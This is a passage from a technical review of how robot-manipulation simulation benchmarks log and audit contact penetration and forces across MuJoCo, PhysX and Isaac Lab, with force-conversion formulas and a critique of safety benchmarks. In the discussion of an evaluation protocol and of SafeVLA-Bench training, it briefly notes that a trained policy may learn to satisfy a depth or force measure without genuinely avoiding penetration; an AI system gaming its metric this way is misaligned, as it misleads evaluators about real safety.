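| Tangential impulse | pair | N·s |
| Number of contact points | pair | – |
| Position and orientation | body | m, quaternion |
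| Linear and angular velocity of the centre of mass | body | m/s, rad/s |
| Joint targets, joint forces, other commands | robot | engine's units |

If an engine gives a full impulse vector J at a contact point with normal n, the two parts are

J_n = J · n, J_t = J − J_n n

Summing the forces over a pair's contact points removes some of the arbitrariness in how a solver divides the load among them. The row should still include the collision shapes, because the can and the basket are each made of many convex pieces, and the false contact arose between two specific pieces.

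The contact normal was one of the best clues in RoboTwin, though it may look redundant next to the depth. Zhou and colleagues examined 1,958 contacts between can and basket from the steps just before an ejection, and the normal pointed toward the can's side in all of them. It pointed toward the opposite side in 34 of the 35 deep contacts that began an ejection.

The engine detects collisions before it moves the bodies, so the contacts of a step belong to the poses at its beginning. An adapter that reads everything after the step pairs each contact with poses that are one step too late. A can leaving at 22 m/s moves 88 mm during that step, which makes any comparison of depth and geometry useless.

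The velocities of a free object can be used to check the log. The object's change in momentum over a step should equal the vector sum of its contact impulses plus the gravitational impulse, m g Δt. A large difference means the log is missing a force or the engine has rescaled the masses for that contact.

The evaluation logs the robot's inputs before each step so that someone can replay the rollout later. SimuGuard stores joint drive targets and forces in PhysX. In MuJoCo it stores control inputs, applied forces and the poses of bodies that the program moves directly. It also stores whatever the benchmark's own code writes into the simulation between steps, which is easy to overlook. For example, the version of robosuite (a robot-simulation library) that LIBERO uses changes the solver's starting guess before each step. Zhou and colleagues exactly reproduced all 400 of their LIBERO rollouts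 with the recorded guess, but none of the 33 they tried without it.

Finally, each file needs a header with the engine and its version, the solver, the step length, the number of iterations, the contact and rest offsets, and the depenetration limit or softness settings. The name of the simulation framework is not enough. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that an experiment in Isaac Lab, NVIDIA's robot learning framework, may run on PhysX or on a version of MuJoCo's solver, and that the two make different contact errors.

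### What the engines return

| Interface | Depth | Load |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo's contact list and force function | signed separation for each contact | force in newtons, split into normal and tangential parts |
| PhysX contact report, in SAPIEN and Isaac Sim | signed separation for each contact point | impulse in newton-seconds, along the normal |
| Isaac Lab's contact sensor | none | force, with duration and an average contact point |

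SimuGuard reads individual contacts from PhysX in both SAPIEN, the PhysX-based simulator that RoboTwin runs on, and Isaac Sim, NVIDIA's own simulator. In RoboDojo, Zhou and colleagues had to turn on the contact report in the code that loads the objects. The impulses in the contact report leave out friction, so the log should record the tangential impulse as missing, not as zero.

Physics engines also report contacts in different units. MuJoCo reported a force of 412 N for the mug in the microwave, which is an impulse of 0.82 N·s over its 2 ms step. In RoboDojo, PhysX reported an impulse of 1.08 N·s at one contact point between a test tube and its rack, which is a force of 270 N over a 4 ms step. Storing impulses for both engines avoids mixing units, and the impulses can be converted later to forces for comparison with what a material can withstand.

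The contact normal's direction also depends on the engine. In PhysX it points from the second shape to the first, and in MuJoCo from the first to the second. Some simulators return no contact pairs. Rigid IPC records only the smallest distance in the scene, so Zhou and colleagues had to treat every pair of bodies as touching whenever that distance fell below 5 mm.

Isaac Lab's sensor is the most convenient of these interfaces but the least useful for an audit. It doesn't report penetration depth, and its basic output is the net force on each body, in which opposing forces cancel. If a gripper holds a 100 g cube and each finger presses with 40 N, the two pushes cancel and friction carries the cube's weight of about 1 N. A net-force sensor on the cube reads about 1 N if it includes friction and zero if it adds only normal forces, whether each finger presses with 40 N or 400 N.

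A separate reading for each finger solves the problem for the cube, but not for a peg jammed in a hole. The hole's opposite walls belong to the same body, so their pushes cancel even within the single peg-hole pair. The log therefore needs both the vector sum of the normal impulses, which determines how the object moves, and the sum of their magnitudes, which shows how hard the walls squeeze it. The sum of magnitudes is less trustworthy because it includes any arbitrary internal forces that the solver reports.

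The 60 g test tube left the rack at 4.31 m/s, so it gained about 0.26 N·s of momentum, a quarter of the impulse reported at that one contact point. Other contacts may have pushed the tube back, or the reported impulse may not be the one that moved it. An evaluator could find out from the full list of contacts and velocities for that step.

### What recording costs

SimuGuard wraps the function that advances the physics, so the benchmark and the policy run unmodified. Zhou and colleagues tracked 59 bodies in RoboTwin and 26 in RoboDojo, and their trajectories were identical with recording on and off.

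| Engine | Added time per step | Storage per step | Effect on running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPIEN | 7.5–11.6 ms | 85–105 bytes | – |
| MuJoCo, LIBERO | 2.8 ms | 659 bytes | 23% longer |
| Isaac Sim | 6.9–18.4 ms | – | 3–7% of the rollout's time |

The 96 failed RoboTwin rollouts that Zhou and colleagues replayed average about 25,000 steps, so recording adds three to five minutes to each. Their 400 LIBERO rollouts total 1.88 million steps, so recording all of them adds about an hour and a half of computing and 1.2 GB of data. That seems like a small overhead for results that people will cite.

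Logging every field above would take more space. The pose and velocity of a single body need 52 bytes as 32-bit numbers, so SimuGuard's 85 to 105 bytes in SAPIEN must involve compression or omit some data. Twenty bodies need about 1 kB per step without contact data, or about 26 MB for a rollout of 25,000 steps. However, most bodies in a scene are still most of the time, so their data compresses well.

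### Checking the depth against the geometry

MuJoCo reported a penetration depth of 242.8 mm for the mug in the microwave, which is larger than most mugs and about 170 times the overlap found by its own distance query. Sorting the LIBERO rollouts by reported depth would probably put this one at the top, even though the overlap was only about a millimetre. However, the solver did apply the reported 412 N force. The log should therefore keep the reported depth, which corresponds to that force, and also store the geometric depth from the distance query.

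A check on a reported contact has to run on different code from the engine that reported it, because querying the same engine again can repeat the mistake. When Zhou and colleagues took 20 false contacts from RoboTwin and passed the recorded poses to PhysX's contact code outside the simulator, the code returned all 20 again.

A separating-axis test looks for a direction along which two convex shapes don't overlap. For RoboTwin's stacked bowls, this test was used to check 21 contacts that PhysX had reported as deeper than 5 mm at the start of an artifact. In 16 of them, the pieces did not intersect and were up to 21.7 mm apart, although PhysX had reported depths of 6 to 58 mm. In four, the pieces overlapped by 11.7 to 18 mm, and PhysX had reported the depth correctly. The last contact could not be reproduced. All the true depths fall within the range of the false ones, so no depth threshold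 could have separated them.

Tang and colleagues give an algorithm for a check of this kind in IndustReal, where a robot inserts a plug into a socket:

1. Sample 1,000 points on or inside the plug's mesh.
2. Move the points to the plug's current pose and express them in the socket's coordinates.
3. For each point, find the closest point on the socket's mesh.
4. If the point lies inside the socket's material, take the distance to that closest point as its depth.
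5. Return the largest depth.

With v_i for the sampled points and S for the socket's surface, the result is

d = max over all v_i inside the socket of ( min over s in S of ‖v_i − s‖ )

The algorithm runs on the GPU and is short enough to add to most evaluation scripts. Any error makes the measured depth too small, because the deepest point may lie between two samples. On a round peg 16 mm across and 50 mm long, 1,000 points spread evenly over the surface would sit about 1.7 mm apart, three times the clearance of IndustReal's holes. These gaps hardly matter when the peg's whole side sinks into the wall, but the algorithm can miss a small overlap at a corner.

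Thin walls cause a worse problem. No point inside a 4 mm wall is more than 2 mm from a surface, so the algorithm never returns more than 2 mm there, even if the peg has gone halfway through. An engine's penetration depth can be much larger because it is the distance a whole body must move to get free. For thin containers such as RoboTwin's basket, a distance test between the same two convex pieces is the better comparison.

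The printed algorithm also handles only one pair of poses. Tang and colleagues write that they ran it each episode, while *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes the released code as running it every step. An evaluation needs to run it every step, because checking only the final pose would miss a peg that passed through the wall on its way in and came to rest properly.

The check tests whether the engine measured its own geometry correctly if it uses the collision shapes, and whether the scene is physically possible if it uses the original mesh. With the original mesh, its results will differ from the solver's wherever a convex hull fills a hollow. The check should also cover nearby pairs for which the engine lists no contact, because engines can miss real overlaps. A list of the objects and containers that matter for each task, like the one in SimuGuard, would keep the number of pairs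 manageable.

### From the log to a few numbers

The log has 25,000 rows per rollout, too many to read, so the evaluation has to compute summary measures from it for each pair of bodies. Let δ_k be the penetration depth at step k (zero if the bodies are apart), J_k the summed magnitude of the normal impulse, Δt the step length and K the number of steps in the rollout.

- Maximum depth: the largest δ_k
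- Share of steps above a tolerance τ: the number of steps with δ_k > τ, divided by K
- Depth over time: Σ δ_k Δt
- Peak step impulse: the largest J_k
- Impulse per contact event: Σ J_k over the steps of one event

A contact event is an unbroken run of steps in which two bodies touch. Contacts flicker on and off near zero depth, so a single threshold would split one grasp into dozens of events. Separate thresholds for start and end prevent this. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a simulated touch sensor that registers contact above 0.5 mm of overlap and stops registering it below 0.2 mm, and an event counter can work the same way. But under MuJoCo's default settings a resting block sinks in by only 0.4 mm, so some scenes would need a lower start threshold.

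The measures give conflicting results, so a report needs more than one. The table below compares the can from RoboTwin with an invented grasp in which a finger penetrates an object by 1 mm for two seconds and presses with 10 N. Both rollouts last 20 seconds, with a 4 ms step.

| Measure | Can, 27.5 mm for one step | Finger, 1 mm for 2 s |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth | 27.5 mm | 1 mm |
| Share of steps above 0.5 mm | 0.02% | 10% |
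| Depth over time | 0.11 mm·s | 2 mm·s |
| Peak step impulse | 0.22 N·s | 0.04 N·s |
| Impulse per contact event | 0.22 N·s | 20 N·s |

Maximum depth and peak impulse flag the can, and the other three measures flag the finger. You can learn little about the finger from the impulse per event alone, because any long grasp accumulates impulse. It is most useful for short events, where the step length and the softness of the contact affect the peak but barely change the total.

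Maximum depth alone is a poor detector of artifacts. Zhou and colleagues tested it on 4,800 RoboLab rollouts, setting the threshold to flag 15.9% of them, the same share as SimuGuard's rule, which detects sudden motion after a contact. Only 13% of the rollouts flagged by maximum depth contained a real artifact, compared with 26% for SimuGuard's rule. Maximum depth found 34% of all artifacts, compared with 84% for SimuGuard's rule. These results rely on one person's judgement of 200 rollouts, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the gap in artifacts found is wide.

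### What published work measures

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, a survey from October 2026, covers 113 methods and distinguishes the reference, a pose or motion that researchers score before anything runs, from the rollout. Most published penetration depths describe references. Among the papers where the author could determine the answer, 12% report anything about the physical plausibility of contact. The author found no paper that measured depth in the simulation its policy ran in, but concedes that the literature search missed a highly relevant paper and probably others, so "no paper" may mean "very few".

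The survey quotes penetration tolerances from two papers. TopoRetarget, which transfers recorded human hand motions to robot hands, aims for at most 1 mm of penetration and allows 30 mm at the extreme. It reports the maximum depth and the share of frames deeper than 2 mm, but does not measure penetration again after a policy has followed the motion. BimanGrasp generates two-handed grasps and rejects any whose total penetration exceeds 1.5 mm. The total includes each hand's overlap with the object, with itself and with the other hand.

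Grasps that pass such a test in one simulator may fail in another. BimanGrasp's grasps succeeded 54% of the time in Isaac Gym, an older NVIDIA simulator. When BiDexGrasp ran the same grasps in MuJoCo with less friction, about half as many succeeded and the penetration exceeded a centimetre. Both the engine and the friction changed, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more.

D-Grasp gives the best reason to measure penetration depth in rollouts. It reports in its appendix that a reference grasp with deep penetration can raise the success rate, because the object gets entangled in the hand's mesh and cannot fall. If an evaluation records success without depth, readers cannot distinguish these grasps from skilled ones.

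The survey proposes an evaluation protocol that would close part of this gap, but nobody has run it yet. For contact, researchers would report the maximum and mean penetration depth per rollout and the share of frames with penetration deeper than 2 mm, over 100 simulated rollouts. They would also state the density of the sampled points and the solver's depenetration settings, and show at least one rendered rollout.

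It also requires that the code measuring depth not be used to compute the reward or end a rollout, since a policy can learn to satisfy the measure without avoiding penetration. IndustReal would fail this requirement because Tang and colleagues used the same depth measure to train and judge their policies. A second measure with different sample points would make their result more convincing.

The protocol counts frames, so it can miss a one-step event if a frame spans several physics steps. It also doesn't require impulse or force measurements, so a hand could crush an object without affecting the reported figures. The 2 mm threshold comes from TopoRetarget, and the survey describes it as a convention, not a physical limit. The threshold is more than three times the clearance of IndustReal's holes, which makes it far too loose for inserting pegs. It may be too strict for hands, since recorded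 human grasps in the GRAB dataset average 3.25 mm of penetration under a similar measurement.

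## How can a simulated force be compared with what materials and sensors can bear?

A simulated contact force may exceed the breaking load listed on a force sensor's data sheet. Both numbers are in newtons, but the breaking load refers to a real collision, which often takes several milliseconds, while the simulated force may come from a collision that the engine resolved in a single physics step. The two collisions have roughly the same impulse, but their peak forces can differ several times over. An evaluator therefore has to convert the simulated force before comparing it with a material or sensor limit.

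### From impulse to peak force

If the contact solver stops a body of mass m and speed v within one step of length Δt, it reports the force

F = J / Δt = m v / Δt

where J is the contact impulse. A 1 kg body moving at 0.25 m/s needs 0.25 N·s to stop, so the engine reports 125 N with a 2 ms step and 250 N with a 1 ms step.

Real surfaces give way a little. Suppose the contact behaves like a spring of stiffness k. The body stops when the spring has taken up all its kinetic energy:

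½ m v² = ½ k x², so x = v √(m/k) and F = k x = v √(k m)

The force rises and falls like half a sine wave, and the contact lasts

T = π √(m/k)

With a stiffness of 100,000 N/m, the same body sinks in 0.8 mm, the force peaks at 79 N, and the body leaves the surface after about 10 ms. These formulas don't include the step length.

The one-step force equals the spring force when Δt = √(m/k), which is 3.2 ms in this example. The one-step force is too high if the step is shorter than this and too low if it is longer. For a 100 g object on the same surface, the two forces are equal at a step of 1 ms. An engine with rigid contact and a 2 ms step would therefore report 12.5 N when the real peak would be 25 N.

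Soft contact has a similar problem. Under MuJoCo's default damping, with a time constant τ and no other forces, the peak force is about 2mv/τ. This peak occurs at first contact, when a real contact force would still be close to zero. With the default τ of 20 ms, it is about 25 N for the 1 kg body, less than a third of the spring estimate.

| Contact model for 1 kg at 0.25 m/s | Peak force |
|---|---|
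| Stopped in one step of 4 ms | 63 N |
| Stopped in one step of 2 ms | 125 N |
| Stopped in one step of 1 ms | 250 N |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 20 ms | about 25 N |
| MuJoCo, time constant of 4 ms | about 125 N |
| Spring of 100,000 N/m | 79 N |

The points above apply to impacts. A steady force, such as that of a gripper holding a cube or an arm leaning on a table, needs no conversion if the simulated motors have realistic limits.

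### Converting a logged impact

For a short impact, an evaluator can estimate the real peak in five steps.

1. Add up the normal impulses from first touch until the bodies stop approaching each other. Call the sum J_c.
2. Find the effective mass m of the pair. For two free bodies, 1/m = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂. For a robot link, the engine's mass matrix gives the mass that the arm presents at that point and in that direction.
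3. Find the stiffness k of the pair from 1/k = 1/k₁ + 1/k₂, using force and indentation measured on the real parts.
4. Estimate the peak force as J_c √(k/m) and the duration as π √(m/k).
5. Compare the result with a limit on the same quantity at the same place.

The first step leaves out the rebound because it doesn't raise the peak force, even though a perfectly springy contact delivers as much impulse again while pushing the body away. If the robot keeps pushing during the impact, its push adds to the impulse. A push of 20 N over 5 ms adds 0.1 N·s, which is significant compared with the tap's 0.25 N·s, so the evaluator should subtract that impulse and add the steady force back at the end.

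The third step is the hardest, because stiffness is rarely constant. *HolidayFactory 1.0* cites measurements by Achilli and colleagues on a silicone robot fingerpad, where the force rose from 1.1 to 11.7 N as the indentation grew from 1.6 to 4.3 mm. The pad's average stiffness was about 700 N/m over the first 1.6 mm and about 3,900 N/m over the rest. The formula with a single k is too crude for such a pad, but the peak force can still be calculated from energy. It is the force reached when the area under the force-indentation curve equals the kinetic energy of the impact.

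A 100 g object moving at 0.25 m/s has 3.1 mJ of kinetic energy. Linear interpolation between the pad's measured points gives a peak force of roughly 4 N, compared with 12.5 N from a rigid engine with a 2 ms step. A 1 kg object at the same speed has 31 mJ, but the pad absorbs only about 18 mJ by the last measured point. The peak must therefore exceed the 11.7 N measured there, but these measurements can't show by how much.

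A sensor adds a further conversion, because its electronics smooth the signal. Suppose a wrist sensor has a simple low-pass filter with a cutoff frequency f. A constant force F that lasts for a time Δt then produces a highest reading of

F (1 − e^(−2π f Δt))

A filter with a 30 Hz cutoff lowers the peak of the 125 N pulse to 39 N and the peak of the 250 N pulse to 43 N. The twofold difference between the two step lengths nearly disappears because a filter that is slow compared with the pulse responds to the impulse. The filter lowers the 79 N half-sine to 48 N, which is higher than the other two mainly because the spring also pushes the body back, adding impulse.

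The filtered force predicts what the sensor will report, so an evaluator should compare it with the sensor's measuring range. To predict whether the sensor will break, the evaluator should compare the unfiltered estimate from the fourth step with the overload rating, because the metal inside the sensor carries the load before any electronics smooth the signal.

The load on a sensor also depends on its position. Part of the force of a blow to the fingers accelerates the hand, so a wrist sensor carries only the rest. If the hand weighs 1 kg and the arm behind the sensor has an effective mass of 3 kg, the sensor carries about three quarters of the contact force, or 59 N of the 79 N.

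The tactile skin on HolidayFactory's robot hand contains small magnets, and sensors under the skin register how far each magnet moves. Two contacts with the same total load produce different readings if one presses on a broad face and the other on a narrow ridge. A log that has only a force for each pair of bodies therefore can't be compared with such a sensor. The simulator must also supply the contact area or the pressure, which point-contact engines don't do directly.

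### What counts as too much

Materials fail under local pressure, so the same force can be harmless on a broad surface and damaging on a small tip. For a sphere of radius R pressed against a flat surface, Hertz's theory gives the highest pressure as

p₀ = (6 F E² / (π³ R²))^(1/3)

where E is the combined elastic modulus of the two materials. A metal begins to yield just below its surface when p₀ reaches about 1.6 times its yield strength Y. Solving for the force gives

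F_yield = π³ R² (1.6 Y)³ / (6 E²)

The force at which yielding starts grows with the square of the tip's radius. For a steel tip on an aluminium alloy with a yield strength of 275 MPa and a combined modulus of 59 GPa, it is about 3 N if the radius is 5 mm and about 320 N if the radius is 50 mm. The 79 N tap would be well within the limit for the blunt tip but about 25 times the limit for the sharp one. This limit is cautious, because a visible dent takes a much larger force than first yield. The radius has to come from the original drawing of the part, since a collision shape made of flat facets doesn't have one.

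*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which adds safety scores to existing simulation benchmarks, uses the torque limits of robot joints. For the Franka Panda, a common research arm, it gives limits of 87 N·m for the first four joints and 12 N·m for the wrist joints. A sideways force of 60 N applied 20 cm from a wrist joint reaches that joint's limit. The benchmark applies 87 N·m to every joint, which the paper calls lenient for the wrist.

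The usual reference for contact with people has been ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for robots that work alongside humans. It sets limits for each region of the body and allows twice as much force in a brief impact as in a sustained squeeze. ISO 10218-2:2025, the safety standard for industrial robot applications, now includes the specification's requirements for collaborative work. The spring formula also applies to contact with people, but it needs the stiffness of the body part the robot hits, so a force logged against a rigid simulated cabinet doesn't show how much force a hand in the same place would have received.

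The table puts these figures next to the quantity that each one limits.

| What could fail | Figure | Compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium under a steel tip of 5 mm radius | 3 N at first yield | unfiltered peak force |
| The same under a tip of 50 mm radius | 320 N at first yield | unfiltered peak force |
| Silicone fingerpad | 11.7 N, the highest load measured | force at the pad |
| Fragile object in *SafeVLA-Bench* | 50 N, an optional stricter ceiling | force between held object and furniture |
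| Any contact in *SafeVLA-Bench* | 200 N | peak force of any contact |
| Franka Panda, joints 1–4 | 87 N·m | torque at each joint |
| Franka Panda, wrist joints | 12 N·m | torque at each joint |
| Wrist force sensor, range | data sheet | filtered force at the wrist |
| Wrist force sensor, overload | data sheet | unfiltered force at the wrist |
| Gripper, rated force | data sheet | steady force at each finger |

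These figures differ in reliability. The joint torques are hardware ratings. The fingerpad measurements stop at 11.7 N, and the pad may survive much more. Fan and colleagues chose 50 N and 200 N as stand-ins for a whole class of contacts, and no one calibrated them on a particular glass or cupboard door. For a fragile object, a drop test or a slow crush test on a few samples would be more informative than any general figure. Sensor and gripper ratings vary so much between models that only the data sheet for the unit on the robot is useful.

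A force limit can produce both false alarms and misses. With a 1 ms step, a rigid engine computes 250 N for the 1 kg tap, which exceeds the 200 N ceiling, although the real contact would peak at 79 N. The can that left its basket at 22 m/s received about 54 N over its 4 ms step, which many sensors would survive. The 10 g can would have had to leave at 80 m/s to reach 200 N within one such step. A force limit tests whether hardware would suffer, not whether the motion was physically possible, so a light object can pass the check even when its motion is impossible.

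### How well simulators match measured impacts

The conversion assumes that the simulated impulse is about right. *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) provides the best evidence on this. It used 550 recorded tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table, and tuned the friction, stiffness and damping of Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet so that each engine matched the recorded motion as closely as possible, with a physics step of about 0.7 ms.

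| Engine | Position error, share of cube width | Rotation error | Fitted friction (measured: 0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 13.5% | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| MuJoCo | 25.1% | 21.7° | 0.22 |
| Bullet | 14.9% | 16.5° | 0.36 |

These are averages over whole trajectories, including the tumbling after the first impact, when small errors grow. Acosta and colleagues conclude that the engines reproduce impacts with little bounce surprisingly well but generally fail to reproduce bounce. In some tosses, the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and the two came to rest on different faces.

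This failure causes only a modest error in the impulse. A body of mass m that hits at speed v and rebounds at a fraction e of that speed receives an impulse of (1 + e)mv. The real cube had an e of about 0.125, so an engine that leaves out the bounce underestimates the impulse of a head-on impact by about 11%.

The peak force is much less certain. Above a certain threshold, the contact stiffness hardly affected the cube's simulated motion, and Acosta and colleagues conclude that users don't need to identify contact parameters extensively. That helps with predicting motion but not force, because the peak force grows with the square root of the stiffness. If a stiffness ten times higher fits the motion equally well, the recorded tosses are consistent with peak forces that differ by a factor of about three.

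The fitted values also don't describe the materials. With Drake's best-fitting stiffness of 10,800 N/m, the spring formula predicts that a 0.37 kg cube landing at 1 m/s would sink almost 6 mm into the table, and damping would reduce this only somewhat. A real acrylic cube doesn't sink that far into a wooden table. The engine still reproduces the motion because the cube stops quickly either way, but the force it computes is that of a much softer contact.

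Acosta and colleagues found that MuJoCo produced longer contacts with lower peak forces than the other engines, and that no change of parameters improved its average error across all tosses. NVIDIA's older Isaac Gym simulator didn't let users change its contact softness at the time, and they left it out because it was too inaccurate on the cube data.

In a second test, Acosta and colleagues compared Drake and MuJoCo simulations with 50 ms of each landing from 22 recorded jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. They started each simulation just before impact and applied the motor torques recorded on the real robot. Both engines predicted the pelvis's vertical speed and its rate of change well. Comparing the rate of change is closer to a test of force, because a body's acceleration is the net force on it divided by its mass. But the pelvis sits above springy legs, and Cassie's feet have rubber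 pads, so a sharp peak in force at the foot would not show in the pelvis's motion. MuJoCo's accuracy on these landings barely depended on its stiffness setting either.

Neither test compared simulated contact forces with measured ones. Later work on robot arms has also validated motion rather than force. *Impact-Aware Robotic Manipulation* (2024) tests whether a simulator predicts the sudden change in velocity when a robot makes several contacts at once. Real contacts that should be simultaneous never quite are, and vibrations follow the impact, so the response right after it varies unpredictably between repetitions. The paper therefore uses the simulated velocity jump to plan the robot's motion and measures how much correction the controller has to add, which is little if the prediction is good, rather than comparing velocity signals directly. If the real response differs at every repetition,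 a single simulated peak force can't be right for all of them, and it would be more honest to report a range.

HolidayFactory proposes finer measures of contact. Its tests press or twist a simulated fingertip against a rigid plane and look at three things: how the pressure grows with depth, how the damping changes during loading and unloading, and how well the contact resists twisting. For the last one it uses an effective friction radius,

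r = |torque| / (μ · normal force)

where μ is the friction coefficient. A larger radius means more resistance to twisting for the same squeeze. With contact patches, the radius grew as the finger pressed deeper. With a point-contact setup it was larger and almost constant. This bears on a weakness that Acosta and colleagues saw in Cassie's landings, where some real feet twisted the robot less than the simulated ones. They suspected that a real foot resists twisting over its whole contact area, which a single contact point cannot do.

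These measures would be useful in an evaluation because a grasp can hold an object's weight and still let it rotate. But so far, Holiday Robotics has compared them only with a numerical solution of the same equations. The tests show that the code solves its contact law correctly, but they include no hardware measurements to show whether silicone follows that law.

The solver can matter as much as the contact law. HolidayFactory ran a task in which soft fingertips lift a heavy battery, using two different solvers with the same collision detection, starting state and joint targets. The battery was lifted in all 20 rollouts with HolidayFactory's own solver, but in at most one with MuJoCo's. In one illustrated rollout with MuJoCo's solver, the simulation jumped abruptly and produced non-finite values a few milliseconds later. A peak force from such a rollout would be meaningless. The comparison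 doesn't show which solver is better, because HolidayFactory tuned the grasp using its own solver.

### Benchmarks that score force and damage

Several benchmarks now count excessive force as a failure even if the robot completes its task. *SafeVLA-Bench* is the best documented. It evaluates vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, without changing the original tasks. Fan and colleagues ran 18 policies on LIBERO and nine on RoboCasa-365, a newer version of RoboCasa, totaling 22,500 rollouts. A rollout counts as unsafe if it breaks any rule that applies to the task. The rules cover contact force, tilting or dropping a held object, moving a bystander object by more than 5 mm, motor torque, and contact between parts of the arm.

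Fifteen LIBERO policies each succeeded in more than 90% of rollouts but were unsafe in 18 to 28% of rollouts. In RoboCasa-365, each policy broke a rule in 38 to 56% of its successful rollouts. Contact force contributed a good deal to both results, exceeding 200 N at least once in 12.2% of LIBERO rollouts and 40.3% of RoboCasa-365 rollouts.

To distinguish slight excesses from severe ones, the benchmark also computes a severity between 0 and 1. For a peak force F, it is

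d = min(1, max(0, F − 200 N) / 200 N)

A peak of 201 N has a severity of 0.005, and any peak of 400 N or more has a severity of 1. The 400 N comes from the factor of two in ISO/TS 15066, which Fan and colleagues adopt as a rule of thumb. The formula uses the reported peak without correction, so the severity also depends on step length and contact softness. If the engine stops a 1 kg body moving at 0.4 m/s in one step, the severity is 0 with a 2 ms step and 1 with a 1 ms step.

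The choice of ceiling has a large effect on the scores. Fan and colleagues rescored the same rollouts with two other ceilings and left the remaining rules as they were:

| Force ceiling | Safe rollouts, LIBERO | Safe rollouts, RoboCasa-365 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 60.9% | 26.3% |
| 200 N | 78.1% | 49.1% |
| 500 N | 87.0% | 76.8% |

They describe the ranking of policies as stable under moderate changes to the thresholds. This is fair on average over all the rules, but less so for force. Raising the force ceiling from 200 to 500 N changed the safest policy in all five test suites. That is a factor of 2.5, and the choice of contact softness alone can change a peak force by more. The absolute rates and the top of the ranking therefore reflect the thresholds and contact settings as well as the policies.

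Most of the excesses are short. Fan and colleagues store one value per 50 ms control step, and in a typical unsafe rollout the force was above the ceiling for only one step at a time in LIBERO and four in RoboCasa-365. When they required the force to stay above 200 N for at least two steps, 64% of the force violations in LIBERO and 30% of those in RoboCasa-365 disappeared. This rule can remove solver spikes, but it also removes real impacts and keeps only sustained pushing. The 1 kg tap lasts 10 ms, and a hard collision that cracks a glass would be over well before the second control step.

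Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the force peaks behind these violations come partly from the engine rather than the policies, and that MuJoCo smooths out brief impacts. Zhou and colleagues audited the same family of benchmarks, and their results give a rough idea of how much sudden launches contribute. They found a contact artifact in 2 of 400 LIBERO rollouts (0.5%) and 5 of 300 RoboCasa rollouts (1.7%), far below the 12% and 40% with excessive force. Launched objects therefore explain few of the violations. But the audit's detector detects sudden motion, so it would miss an object that the solver squeezes with 300 N from both sides without moving it.

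On a knob-turning task in LIBERO, even the safest policy broke a rule in 89.5% of its successful runs. The only rules that apply to this task limit contact force, motor torque and contact between parts of the arm. Motor torque never exceeded its limit anywhere in the benchmark, and self-contact was rare, so contact force is almost certainly the cause. Either every policy pushes on the knob far too hard, or the physics engine computes an unrealistic force when a finger wedges against it. Fan and colleagues leave open whether the violation is avoidable. Using a spring scale to measure the force needed to turn a real stove knob would do much to settle this.

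In one stored LIBERO starting state, the first recorded frame has a contact force above 200 N, before the policy could have caused it. This state accounts for 12 unsafe rollouts. Fan and colleagues left them in the results because they change any one score by at most half a percentage point. An evaluator can find such cases by checking the force at the first step, and has little reason to attribute them to the policy.

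Safety scores can also serve as training data. Fan and colleagues trained one policy, π0.5, to prefer its safe successes over its unsafe ones on one part of LIBERO, and its average share of safe rollouts rose from 85.0% to 90.8%. This result is very little evidence about force, because 98% of the rule violations in the policy's unsafe successes on that part of LIBERO came from moving bystander objects and only 2% from contact force. If the training were repeated on tasks where most violations come from force, the policy might learn gentler contact, or it might learn to avoid whatever makes the engine report a spike.

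Other benchmarks measure different quantities under similar names. Fan and colleagues describe three:

- OopsieVerse converts contact force, heat and liquid into damage and tracks each object's health on a scale from 0 to 100. A rollout counts as safe only if every object's health stays above 95. Its developers set the damage parameters for each object by hand.
- ManiSkill-HAB, a benchmark of household tasks, limits the robot's cumulative collision force, with ceilings in the kilonewtons.
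- OmniGuide, a method for steering policies, reports only whether the arm touched the furniture, with a threshold of 0.5 N.

*ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026) likewise names excessive force on fragile objects among the failures that a completed task can hide.

OopsieVerse comes closest to testing what an object can bear, because it sets different limits for a wine glass and a cast-iron pan. It also takes the most work, since every object needs its own parameters and the simulator needs extra code. Cumulative force is an impulse only if each force sample is multiplied by the time between samples before summing. Without that factor, a gentle grip of 10 N sampled 20 times a second adds up to 1 kN after five seconds, and sampling twice as often doubles the total.

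## How much overlap and force variation is normal in a sound rollout?

A block resting on a table in MuJoCo sinks into it by a few tenths of a millimetre at default settings. A sound MuJoCo rollout can also include a centimetre of overlap from a firm grip on a light object, and almost as much from a drop of a few centimetres. So no single depth separates solver noise from a contact artifact. An evaluator needs to know how deeply each pair of bodies normally overlaps at each stage of the task. They can make a first estimate from the contact formulas, then measure the overlap in baseline runs.

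### Resting depth in MuJoCo

A resting body has neither velocity nor acceleration, so the contact equation in MuJoCo's modelling guide reduces to

d k δ = (1 − d) a_u

where δ is the penetration depth, k the stiffness of the virtual spring, d the impedance and a_u the acceleration without the contact force. With the default format for k, which uses the time constant T, the damping ratio ζ and the impedance d_w at the far side of the soft layer, the depth is

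δ = a_u (1 − d) T² ζ² (d_w / d)²

If the impedance is constant, the last factor is 1 and the depth for d = 0.9 is about 0.4 mm. By default, however, the impedance rises from 0.9 to 0.95 over the first millimetre, so both sides of the equation depend on δ. Solving it numerically gives an impedance of 0.913 and a depth of 0.37 mm.

The resting depth doesn't depend on mass because gravity gives every free body the same a_u. In effect, a heavier block gets a proportionally stiffer spring. Entering the stiffness directly doesn't change this, because that "stiffness" is per unit of mass. The resting depth is then a_u (1 − d) / stiffness.

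These values are for a single contact point. A block standing on four corners puts a quarter of its weight on each, and the same calculation gives 0.108 mm. In *Why mean of diagonal elements of matrix A is used in body_invweight0*, a question on MuJoCo's discussion board, the user sunilgora reports a measured resting depth of 0.1077 mm, which matches the formula for a model standing on four points. When sunilgora placed the model's second body 1 m up, the depth rose to 0.1407 mm, although this shouldn't affect how the model resists vertical motion. Sunilgora attributes the difference to MuJoCo's shortcut of averaging the inertia over several directions. The question has no replies, but it suggests that depths from the formula can be off by about 30% for a jointed robot.

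### Squeezing a light object

Under a squeeze, the contact force F and the effective mass m of the pair at that point replace gravity. Since a_u becomes F/m,

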